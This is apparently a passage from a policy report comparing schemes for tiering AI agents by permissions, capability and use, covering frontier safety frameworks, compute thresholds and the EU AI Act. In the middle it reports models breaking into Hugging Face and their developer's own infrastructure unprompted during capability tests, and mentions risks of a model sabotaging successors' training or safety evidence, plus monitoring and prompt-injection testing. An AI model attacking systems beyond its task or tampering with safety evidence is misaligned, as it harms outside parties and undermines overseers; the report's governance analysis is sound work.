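C again lands in the top tier, but narrowly. With an impact rating of 7 instead of 8, it would score 27.4 and drop to Tier 2. A would stay in the bottom tier even if it ran unprompted, because an autonomy rating of 5 would raise its score only to 3.4.

The two schemes disagree about B. Both put it in "Tier 3", which is the highest tier in ARC and the lowest in *Recursive Governance*. ARC counts the sent message as irreversible regardless of who approved it. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula, requiring approval lowers the autonomy score, which is multiplied by the impact score. An agent that needs approval for every action can score at most 0.6 × 10 + 8 = 14, so it stays in the lowest tier even if it makes trades or wire transfers. That makes sense if the approver reads what they approve. IMDA suggests checking this by tracking how often reviewers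 override an agent and how long they take, because a low override rate may mean that they are rubber-stamping. Neither scheme takes these measurements into account.

Neither scheme scores how capable the model is. ARC's guidance is to reassess an agent when its capabilities change, but none of the twelve dimensions would reflect the change. If the company replaced the model in configuration A with a far more capable one, every score in both tables could stay the same. Like Sharkey and colleagues' framework, the two schemes lack an exchange rate between capabilities and affordances.

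Narayanan and Nagaraj handle an agent's reach into other agents separately from its score. They draw the inventory as a graph with an arrow from each agent to the agents that use its output. When an agent fails a test, the system blocks every agent downstream of it, whatever their tiers. In a simulation with 17 agents, they made a trade execution agent fail, which blocked six others and left ten running. One of the six was a report formatter with a score of only 4.8. ARC uses a cruder rule for connected agents, giving a multi-agent system the tier of its riskiest member.

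### What maximums, averages and products reward

A maximum rule such as ARC's is hard to game by adding harmless features, but it hides every difference below the worst score. Configuration C has six 3s. Suppose the company limited C to internal mail, required approval before sending and took away permanent deletion. C would be much safer, but a single remaining 3 would keep it in Tier 3. A company that cares only about its tier has no reason to make any of these changes unless it can eliminate every 3.

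*AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) scores single actions rather than whole agents. A language model, with human review where needed, rates the action from 0 to 1 on dimensions such as consent, privacy and reversibility in each relevant context. The framework then takes a weighted average and converts it to a score out of 100. Under the sample thresholds, an action below 30 goes ahead automatically, one between 30 and 60 gets some safeguard, and one above 60 goes to a human. In the paper's worked example, a web agent about to submit a sign-up form scores 58, so it pauses to confirm the email address and verify the user.

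An action that rates 1.0 on reversibility, the worst possible, and 0.1 on each of nine other equally weighted dimensions scores 19, so the agent goes ahead. Satta Chiris and Mishra also calculate how unevenly the risk is spread, and they recommend a targeted review when a low average hides an outlier. This action would score 54 on their 0–100 concentration scale. But the sample thresholds use only the average, so someone has to add that review separately.

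A third approach multiplies risk factors together. *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025), from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, previews a scheme that calculates risk as criticality × autonomy × permission × impact. A low-risk content helper scores 1, and an agent that can change access policies in a live system scores 48.

Multiplication gives a company credit for partial fixes, such as narrowing one permission, which is why the Cloud Security Alliance likes it. If each factor ran from 1 to 4 and C scored 3 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 144, requiring approval for every action might cut autonomy from 4 to 1 and the whole score to 36. But the company would get the same credit for an approval step that doesn't work, and one low factor can make the score look moderate even when the other three are high. *Recursive Governance* has this weakness in its I × A term, and adding the tool score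 only partly makes up for it.

A more basic problem with averages and products is that the numbers are labels for ordered categories. An average counts the step from a team to the whole enterprise the same as the step from session memory to long-term memory, though nothing in ARC's rubric makes those steps equal. A product also treats an autonomy of 4 as twice an autonomy of 2. A maximum requires only that the categories be ordered and that a 3 mean much the same thing on every dimension.

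Some schemes score technical flaws instead of classifying agents. The one from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, starts with a flaw's severity and raises it according to ten features of the agent that contains the flaw. Each feature, such as autonomy or the breadth of the agent's tools, scores 0, 0.5 or 1.

### Singapore's factors and the Dayos tickets

Version 1.5 of the framework from Singapore's IMDA, published in May 2026, provides two lists of factors for organizations to consider but no formula, so they judge the risk themselves.

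Five factors affect how bad a failure would be: how much error the use case can tolerate, access to sensitive data, access to external systems, the scope of the agent's actions, and how easily people can reverse them. Five affect how likely a failure is: autonomy, task complexity, access to external systems, reliance on an outside provider's agent, and the complexity of the whole system.

External access is on both lists for different reasons. An agent connected to the outside can leak data or disrupt other people's systems, and outsiders can also send it malicious instructions. ARC has dimensions for leaks and disruption but none for exposure to untrusted content. IMDA recommends mapping how untrusted data moves through a system, a method called taint tracing. A map of the email agent would show something that can't be seen from any total, which is that a stranger's message can lead to an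 outgoing email with no check in between only in C.

IMDA's lists don't assign scores, so two organizations can reach different conclusions from the same lists, with no scores to compare to find where they disagreed. IMDA also has no factor for the number of people affected. The closest factor is the number and importance of the business processes the agent supports.

One of IMDA's case studies shows a company turning similar questions into tiers. Dayos, an enterprise automation company based in Singapore, replaced its IT ticketing software with an agent. Before launch, it scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step.

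| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Resolve the ticket once the user confirms |
| 2 | 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnose and propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 3 (highest) | 10% | Production deployments, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

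Dayos sorts jobs rather than agents. ARC would give the ticketing agent one tier, probably the highest, based on the worst thing it can do. Dayos lets the same agent work freely on password resets but keeps it away from production systems. The email company could do the same by letting its agent file mail on its own, requiring approval before it writes to outsiders, and blocking permanent deletion.

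Most of the scoring formulas omit the third question, whether review is realistic, even though a safeguard does little good if nobody has time for it. Dayos's placement of access requests looks doubtful, because it treats them as fully reversible and has the user who filed the ticket confirm the agent's proposed solution. The company can revoke access to a confidential folder, but the user may already have read the contents. The case study reports that Dayos saves $121,000 a year in licensing costs, but it gives no error rates for any tier.

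### What a tier requires

Most of these schemes assign safeguards to each tier but don't specify how much testing to do. In ARC, Tier 1 calls for controls such as documentation, basic human oversight and audit logs. Tier 2 adds controls such as a kill switch and closer monitoring. Tier 3 calls for third-party validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators and perhaps board approval before launch. Third-party validation is presumably a form of testing, but Liu and colleagues don't say how many trials it should include, how hard the validators should attack the agent or how often they should repeat the validation.

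The Cloud Security Alliance maps its tiers to a catalog of about 240 control objectives. High-risk systems must meet nearly all the relevant ones, with "rigorous validation" and red-teaming, in which testers attack the system as an adversary would. The Alliance does not quantify either requirement in its preview. AURA uses its thresholds to decide whether an action needs approval, not to set testing requirements. At Dayos, the tier determines how much the agent may do alone. A reviewer there also audits a sample of Tier 1 tickets every two weeks, after the work is done.

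The pharmaceutical company MSD, another of IMDA's cases, comes closer to linking the two. It sorts agents into five levels of agency, based on factors including permissions, human oversight and access to data. Agents at low levels get a light review, those at middle levels an impact assessment, and those at higher levels an architecture review "and testing where appropriate". For the highest levels, MSD is building software that enforces its policies while agents run, and it won't enable those levels until the software is in place.

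Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, sort deployments into four tiers by the likely consequences of failure and tie the kind of testing to the tier. Low-tier systems may need only a light self-assessment, and moderate ones a standard set of tests with automated monitoring. High-tier systems need extensive structured testing, and critical ones need a formal safety analysis and independent red-teaming. They don't specify how much of any of these is enough.

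Only Narayanan and Nagaraj give numbers. Before an agent in their highest tier can run outside development, it must pass tests for prompt injection and for extreme values in every tool call, and the bank must collect at least 500 records of its written reasoning. The middle tier needs 200 records and the lowest 50, and people must check at least a tenth of them. These samples serve mainly as a baseline for spotting later changes in the agent's reasoning, and their sizes are meant to show what is typical for the agent rather than to find rare failures.

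The lowest tier requires only checks on the overall pattern of outputs, so configuration B, which reads mail from strangers, would get no prompt injection test. Under ARC, the same configuration would get third-party validation.

### Whether anyone has checked the tiers against incidents

There is no evidence for any of these schemes that agents in the higher tiers cause more harm. Liu and colleagues cite real attacks on coding assistants to explain why ARC is needed, but they call their scores illustrative and acknowledge that different users may score the same agent differently. Narayanan and Nagaraj ran a simulation with artificial data and no language model, in which they chose the agent that would fail. Satta Chiris and Mishra offer one sample case. Syed and colleagues say that nobody has validated their framework empirically.

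*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) comes closest to checking such scores against real damage. It compares a machine-learned severity score for threats with the recorded costs of 87 AI incidents and finds a moderate rank correlation of 0.58. This suggests that scores can reflect real damage to some extent, but this one doesn't rate an agent's permissions or autonomy.

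*AgentStripes* (2026), a maturity model that grades agents, describes what a proper test would involve. It combines a score with gates, which are conditions that cap an agent's grade however well it scores. Unlike the other schemes, it makes a falsifiable prediction. One of its hypotheses is that agents capped by the safety gate will commit more violations under attack than agents with the same score that pass it. The smallest difference of interest is 10 percentage points.

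An initial check on 30 software repositories tested the scheme's stability. When the designers perturbed the scoring, the grades based on scores alone changed for a median of 9 repositories, while the final grades, after the gates, changed for at most one. Rules that let one bad property decide the grade are evidently more stable than weighted scores. This doesn't show that the grades are accurate, because a scheme that put every agent in its top tier would be perfectly stable.

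Collecting more incident reports won't by itself show which permissions are dangerous. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalog of publicly disclosed failures, warns that its counts depend on who publishes, that successful safeguards are rarely reported, and that one record may represent one victim or many thousands. If most reported incidents involved agents with write permission, that could mean the permission is dangerous or just that most agents have it. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing how many agents with and without write permission run without incident, and public disclosures don't include those numbers.

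## The case for testing in proportion to what a model is able to do

The scoring schemes could leave configuration A in the same tier even if the company gave it a far more capable model. People who want testing to follow ability regard that as a serious mistake. A list of permissions describes what one customer currently lets a model do, but the model keeps its abilities in every product that uses it. A developer who tests a model with good tools and few restrictions therefore learns something about every product built on it. On this view, the level of testing should depend on what the model could do, even if it currently only summarizes mail.

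### Dangers that a list of permissions leaves out

A new model can cause harm before it is released. Its first users work for its developer, and they may give it more access than any customer would. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes internal deployments and frontier training runs as its highest-risk work, because they can combine advanced abilities with tools, sensitive systems and network access. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a slower risk, that a model helping to build its successors could sabotage their training or tamper with the evidence used to judge their safety.

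In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal tests that involved no customers. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company was running cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards to see everything the models were able to do. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, and they also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it believes, from later tests, that the safeguards in its public products would have prevented the break-in. If so, the models were more dangerous during the test than they would have been in a product with millions of users, yet a scheme that rates risk by the number of users would have rated the test as low risk.

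The incident depended on the agents' access as well as their ability, because they needed a way out. OpenAI responded by pausing frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet.

Theft is another way around permissions. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters or approval steps. The mail server's read-only rule would not bind a thief who took the weights of the model in configuration A. How much theft matters depends on the threat. Anthropic concluded in May 2025 that people seeking help with biological weapons were more likely to get unguarded access through a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats all of a model's safeguards, than through stolen weights. But the harm a jailbreak can do also depends on the model's abilities, and a customer's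 list of permissions doesn't show that risk.

Other people can also give a model permissions after the developer releases it. A developer that sells access to a model doesn't choose every tool its customers connect, and one that publishes the weights gives up what control it had. The email company probably knows a lot about email but very little about whether the model could find a flaw in the mail server. The developer is better placed to test for that, and can do it once for all its customers.

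### How the companies' frameworks work

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for managing severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates such models, found twelve developers with these frameworks when it compiled *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies are built around capability thresholds, abilities that would pose a severe risk without new safeguards. Most also commit the developer to full elicitation, in which testers try to draw out a model's best performance.

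The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers only severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two thresholds each for biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and OpenAI was still using these thresholds in September 2026. A model at the "High" threshold significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" threshold creates a new kind of risk and needs safeguards even during development.

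OpenAI first runs automated tests on every covered model, having set in advance the scores that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. It uses the strongest settings, the best available scaffolding and a version of the model that rarely refuses, and still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. A group of the company's leaders reviews the results to help decide whether to order a more intensive "deep dive", which might involve attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or outside evaluators.

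Affordances enter this framework in two places. First, a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or releasing its weights, can trigger a new round of testing, but only if it could plausibly bring the model to a threshold that existing safeguards don't address. Permission to delete email wouldn't do that, so broad permissions alone don't get a weak model tested. Second, OpenAI may cite restricted permissions as a safeguard when it argues that a misaligned model can't cause severe harm.

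Anthropic's policy has changed more. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. A rewrite in February 2026 separated what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

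Version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026, no longer specifies in advance which evaluations decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, with evidence on each model's capabilities and behavior and an argument about the remaining risk. The reports cover every publicly deployed model and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of high-stakes misalignment or automated research than earlier reports considered. At a minimum, this includes any model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that it is using such a model internally, whether or not it plans to release it.

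Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reserves its most rigorous governance for the threats identified by its main thresholds, called critical capability levels (Google DeepMind, 2025). In version 3.0, one of these levels was the ability to fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at comparable cost. That version also extended the company's safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach the critical levels for AI research. Version 3.1, released on April 17, 2026, added "tracked" levels below the critical ones. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's summary of the update, these trigger a proportionate assessment once a risk becomes significant, so serious testing doesn't have to wait for the critical level.

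The table lists the OpenAI and Anthropic thresholds most relevant to agents. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers don't yet know about.

| | AI research | Cyberattacks | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | As useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | No threshold, but OpenAI is studying how to measure it |
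| OpenAI, Critical | Fully automates AI research, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Develops working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems unaided, or carries out novel attacks given only a goal | As above |
| Anthropic | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles its pace, plausibly because of automation | No separate threshold | Moderate ability to act autonomously and evade oversight, in a system that people rely on heavily and that has extensive access to sensitive assets |

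Anthropic's autonomy threshold depends partly on how a model is used. The policy lists it under the heading "Capability or usage threshold", and a model that was stored and never used could not meet it, because nobody would be relying on that model or giving it access to anything. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a threshold based only on ability, which required stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive on its own. In 2024 the company decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, didn't justify those safeguards, and made it a prompt for further evaluation instead.

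### The trouble with measuring ability

A threshold is useful only if someone can tell whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force. It added that ruling out a crossing with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than the company would like, so it also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work.

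Outsiders have even less evidence. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the company's own research tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

Anthropic has since revised the AI research threshold twice, in April and July. Under the July wording, a model doesn't meet the threshold if overall AI progress stays steady, even if progress would have been far slower without the model. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend will probably stay steady, and the threshold is meant to catch runaway self-improvement. But whether a model meets the threshold now depends partly on the pace of other AI research, which no test of the model can measure.

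Developers also have to judge how often to test. In 2024, Anthropic decided to run full assessments after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) or every six months of accumulated improvements after training. The earlier three-month interval had pushed teams to prioritize how often they tested over how well they tested.

### What happened when a model reached the Critical level

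On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It treated this uncertainty as enough reason to scale up tests of its safeguards, restrict the model's network and tool access, and pause any internal work with Astra that didn't meet the stricter security requirements.

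OpenAI then had to make its tests harder. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Since the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered and used two zero-days. Experts then tried Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. On the browser, it built an attack that ran commands on the host computer once the browser opened a file. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical on September 1. ExploitBench alone could not have settled the rating, because a perfect score doesn't show how much more a model can do.

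It is harder to tell how much the framework slowed development. OpenAI's 2025 text calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On August 18, OpenAI was still describing the update as future work. It had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned run until August 28 while smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. The two-week pause was a response to the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra, so the threshold doesn't explain all of the slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who described OpenAI's decision to inform the government of the delay as voluntary.

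OpenAI released the model on September 3 (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026), less than a month after the first warning. The company planned to offer the model's most advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers and then to approved defenders. So it tested for the model's greatest abilities and used the result to decide who could use each one.

Since then the company has argued for moving the checks earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A rule based on a product's permissions could not require this, because no product exists yet.

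### Compute and revenue as stand-ins for ability

Courts would struggle to apply a law that depended on whether a model could "fully automate" research. State legislatures in the US have used the amount of computation used in training and the developer's revenue, which are easier to establish.

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning by the developer. A company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer. It must then also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, by default every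 three months.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It also uses the 10²⁶ figure, and The Paypers, a trade publication, reports in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect at the start of 2027. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. (The EU's AI Act also uses training compute, with a lower figure of 10²⁵ operations that creates only a presumption.)

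In California, a company that crosses these compute and revenue lines must have a framework, but the law doesn't require any particular test. The company writes its own capability thresholds, chooses its own evaluations, and decides how much to test. It can also revise its thresholds, as long as it publishes the change and a justification. GovAI describes the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for the California and New York laws. OpenAI still calls its Preparedness Framework the basis of its approach, and explains in a separate document how its practices fit the legal requirements.

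Compute is a useful trigger for testing because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and a model can't hide it by underperforming on a test. But compute may no longer track ability well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms have dominated capability growth in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

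This is a problem for a trigger that applies to one model at a time. Anthropic remains a frontier developer under SB 53 as long as it has trained, or begun to train, at least one model above the threshold, so it would still need a framework. But the duties that come with each new frontier model, such as a public report at release, would not apply to a Claude model below the threshold, even if it were the most capable model in the world. The law would not cover a developer whose models all stayed below the threshold.

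The gap will grow if efficiency keeps improving. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two thirds each year, matching a 2026 model that took 10²⁶ operations would take about a ninth as many in 2028. Legislators could lower the compute threshold to keep up, but they would then also cover older, less efficient models that are much less capable for the same compute. SB 53 does provide for an annual review of its definitions, beginning by January 2027.

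Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. Outside estimates could therefore put a model on the wrong side of the compute threshold, so regulators would need developers' own records to enforce it. These figures come from one company, and others may use more compute for the same result. But even one leading developer below the threshold shows that it can miss models it was meant to cover.

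### Regulating the company instead of the model

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company's total compute, or its total spending, may therefore be a better indicator of the danger than the compute used for any one of its models.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in June 2025, proposes that frontier regulation apply to companies with certain characteristics, such as very large spending on AI research and development, instead of to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. A developer can make a model more capable through later training, or by letting it compute for longer before it answers, so the size of the original training run is a weaker guide to capability than it used to be. Many of the risks also depend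 on how the company as a whole guards the weights, controls what its staff may do with unreleased models and protects its research secrets. A high spending threshold would exempt small firms.

The Hugging Face break-in fits this argument. It began during a test in a company's research environment, and the remedies were changes to that environment. A rule that applies to models at release would have come too late, but a rule for the company could have required isolation and monitoring from the start.

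The choice of trigger also matters. SB 53's revenue test would exempt a well-funded laboratory with no product from the heavier duties, however capable its models. A test based on research spending would cover that laboratory, but neither test would cover a small firm that builds a dangerous agent on someone else's powerful open-weight model. A company-based rule also doesn't determine which of a company's models need the most testing, so it still needs capability thresholds or something like them.

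### One threshold for configurations A and C

The main objection to this approach is that the email agent's three configurations use the same model. If that model is below every threshold, the frameworks require no extra testing of configuration C, although it could send a million people's private mail to the wrong addresses. If the model is above a threshold, they require the same demanding tests for configuration A as for C, although A can't change any messages.

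Defenders can answer the first half by saying that the frameworks exist to prevent catastrophes. Anthropic says its policy isn't meant to cover every risk it considers important, and a million misdirected emails would fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. This defense is fair, but defenders who make it concede that some other rule must cover most of the harm an ordinary agent could do.

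They have a better answer to the second half. A read-only rule is less dependable when the model can find unknown flaws in well-protected software, and the company can learn how far to trust the rule only from a test of the model's abilities. The developer has to run that test only once for all its customers, so the burden on configuration A is smaller than it looks. The email company can then concentrate on configuration C and on what the agent does with people's mail.

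OpenAI's own practice mixes the two approaches, with ability determining which models must be monitored and affordances determining which of their runs. After the break-in, OpenAI began to require monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Once it could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra, it extended the requirement to every use of that model with tools. Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, which is a good reason not to apply it everywhere. The rule would distinguish configurations A and C from a model that has no tools, but not from each other, since both use tools to reach the mailbox.

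## The case for testing in proportion to use and number of users

Software that ranks job applicants needs permission only to read their applications, and the model behind it can be mediocre, so a rule based on either permissions or capability might overlook it. The software can still keep people from getting jobs if employers act on its rankings. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers it because of its purpose.

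The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, summarizes the Act as regulating AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The main consideration is purpose for a system and training compute for a model, though a model's number of users can also count. Other laws in the EU and China impose duties on an online service once it has enough users.

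### How a system's purpose sets its class

The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk for AI systems. The Act bans nine practices, such as social scoring. Companies may sell high-risk systems that meet requirements such as testing and human oversight. At the next level down, companies mainly have to disclose their use of AI, and at the lowest level they have no specific duties.

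A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product, or is itself a product, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law. AI for robot-assisted surgery is an example. It can also be high-risk because its purpose is on a list in Annex III of the Act. The list covers particular uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, such as credit and public benefits
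- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the list. They are not binding, and the Commission put them out for consultation before adopting a final version. The list is exhaustive, and intended purpose is "the only relevant determinant" of whether a system is on it. A company can't avoid the high-risk classification by having a person approve what the system does. By contrast, Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula for banks always puts an agent that needs approval for every action in the lowest tier.

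Systems that do only a minor part of a listed job, such as a narrow procedural or preparatory task, can be exempt. A person's role can help show that the task is minor. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, so a program that scores applicants on their personal traits doesn't qualify.

### Agents with many possible uses

An email agent can handle both job applications and lunch invitations, so its purpose is hard to define. The European Commission looks at how the provider, the company that develops and markets the system, presents it in instructions, contracts, advertising and technical documents. If the provider presents the agent as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the agent's purpose includes those uses, particularly where its capabilities make them feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding a use in the terms of service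 isn't enough if the company's examples promote it.

Foreseeable misuse doesn't by itself become part of a system's purpose, according to *Draft guidelines clarify which AI systems are high risk under EU* (2026), from the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor. If the email company clearly rules out hiring and a customer uses the agent for hiring anyway, the company's product doesn't become high-risk. The customer may instead take on the provider's duties for having changed the system's purpose.

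Under the draft, the European Commission would also treat linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose as a single system. Otherwise, a company could use one agent to summarize job applications, a second to compare them and a third to write the shortlist, then argue that none of the three makes a hiring decision.

For the three configurations of the email agent, the draft leads to these results.

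| How the company presents the agent | Configuration A | Configuration B | Configuration C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mail assistant, with high-risk uses clearly excluded in all its materials | Not high-risk | Not high-risk | Not high-risk |
| A tool for ranking job applications that arrive by mail | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk |
| A helper for "anything in your inbox", with no exclusions | Probably high-risk | Probably high-risk | Probably high-risk |

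The class depends only on the row. Configuration C can permanently delete the mail of a million people without being high-risk. Configuration A has just ten users, but it is high-risk if they work in recruitment and the company built it to rank applicants for them. Because C writes to outsiders on its own, the company probably also has to make sure they know they are dealing with AI.

### What testing a high-risk system must undergo

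Article 9 of the Act requires the provider to test a high-risk system before putting it on the market, and at earlier stages as appropriate. The provider must set metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" in advance that suit the system's purpose. For a system that ranks job applicants, the provider might decide how often it may leave a qualified person off the shortlist, and how much that rate may differ between men and women.

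Article 15 also requires the system to be suitably accurate, robust and secure. It must withstand outsiders' attempts to change its behavior by exploiting its weaknesses, a description that fits prompt injection. Under Article 14, human oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. So autonomy matters under the Act, but only once a system's purpose has made it high-risk.

The Act is less demanding about who tests a system and how much. It sets no number of trials. For most Annex III uses, the provider assesses its own system, and only biometrics can require an outside assessor. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "digital omnibus" that amended the Act this summer, lists the specialties in which outside assessors can seek approval. Biometrics is the only Annex III area on the list. The list also includes a code for emerging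 technologies "including Agentic AI", so assessors can apply to handle agents, but a system doesn't need an outside assessment just because it is an agent.

Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. Providers therefore have no official answer yet on what error rate is acceptable for a system that ranks applicants.

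It also has more time to find one. The omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, partly because of the late standards.

| | Original date | Present date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

Systems already on the market get a further exemption. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an Annex III system on sale before December 2, 2027 must meet the requirements only if the provider substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if they are not modified. If the email company launched its applicant ranker in November 2027 and never substantially modified it, the company could sell it to private employers for years without running any of the tests described above.

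### How the Act treats general-purpose models

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Such a model is classified as having systemic risk, and its developer must evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and reduce the risks it finds. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also classify a model trained with less compute as having systemic risk if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

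Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists seven criteria that the Commission must consider when deciding whether a general-purpose AI model has systemic risk (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). Four concern the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, and the kinds of input and output that the model handles. A fifth covers benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including its autonomy and "the tools it has access to". The last two concern the model's reach, namely its impact on the EU market and its number of registered end-users.

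The Annex doesn't assign weights to its seven criteria, and only the one on market impact has a numerical threshold. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact because of its reach if the developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. Meeting this threshold settles only that criterion and doesn't by itself make the model a systemic risk. The Commission could still conclude that a popular but weak model isn't equivalent to the most capable ones.

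There seems to be no public record yet of the Commission designating a model on these criteria. It may have had little need to, since many leading models took more than 10²⁵ operations to train anyway. But the power would let the EU cover a very capable model trained with little compute, which California's law would miss.

The criteria on tools and users are hard to apply when the decision is about a model. The same model has different tools in configurations A and C, and the Annex doesn't specify whether the Commission should consider the tools that come with the model, with the typical product or with the most powerful product. Counting business users is similarly difficult, because an email company with a million customers may be just one business user of the developer whose model it rents.

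The Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can meet their duties for these models, handles both problems better. Its list of risk sources includes the end-users of products that contain the model, so the email company's million customers would count. Developers must also test a model under conditions that match its expected use, for example with equivalent tools and scaffolding. Expected use includes products the developer is planning, as well as products others have built on similar models, if the developer knows about them and can't rule out the same use of its own model. A developer whose customers already run agents like configuration C therefore can't rely on tests in a chat window. But the Code is about severe risks such as large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, so the tests wouldn't cover misdirected invoices.

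Following the Code doesn't create a legal presumption that a developer complies with the Act. The European Parliament notes that only harmonized standards can do that, and as of October 2026 the Commission hadn't yet requested any for general-purpose models. Although the Code is voluntary, the underlying duties are binding and have applied since August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

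European lawmakers included permissions, autonomy and reach in the EU AI Act, but mostly as criteria for classifying models. These properties don't affect how the Act classifies systems, even though companies decide at the system level whether an agent may send or delete data.

### Laws that count users

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has stricter rules for the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The law professor Steve Peers traces this threshold to a tenth of the EU's population (Peers (2026)).

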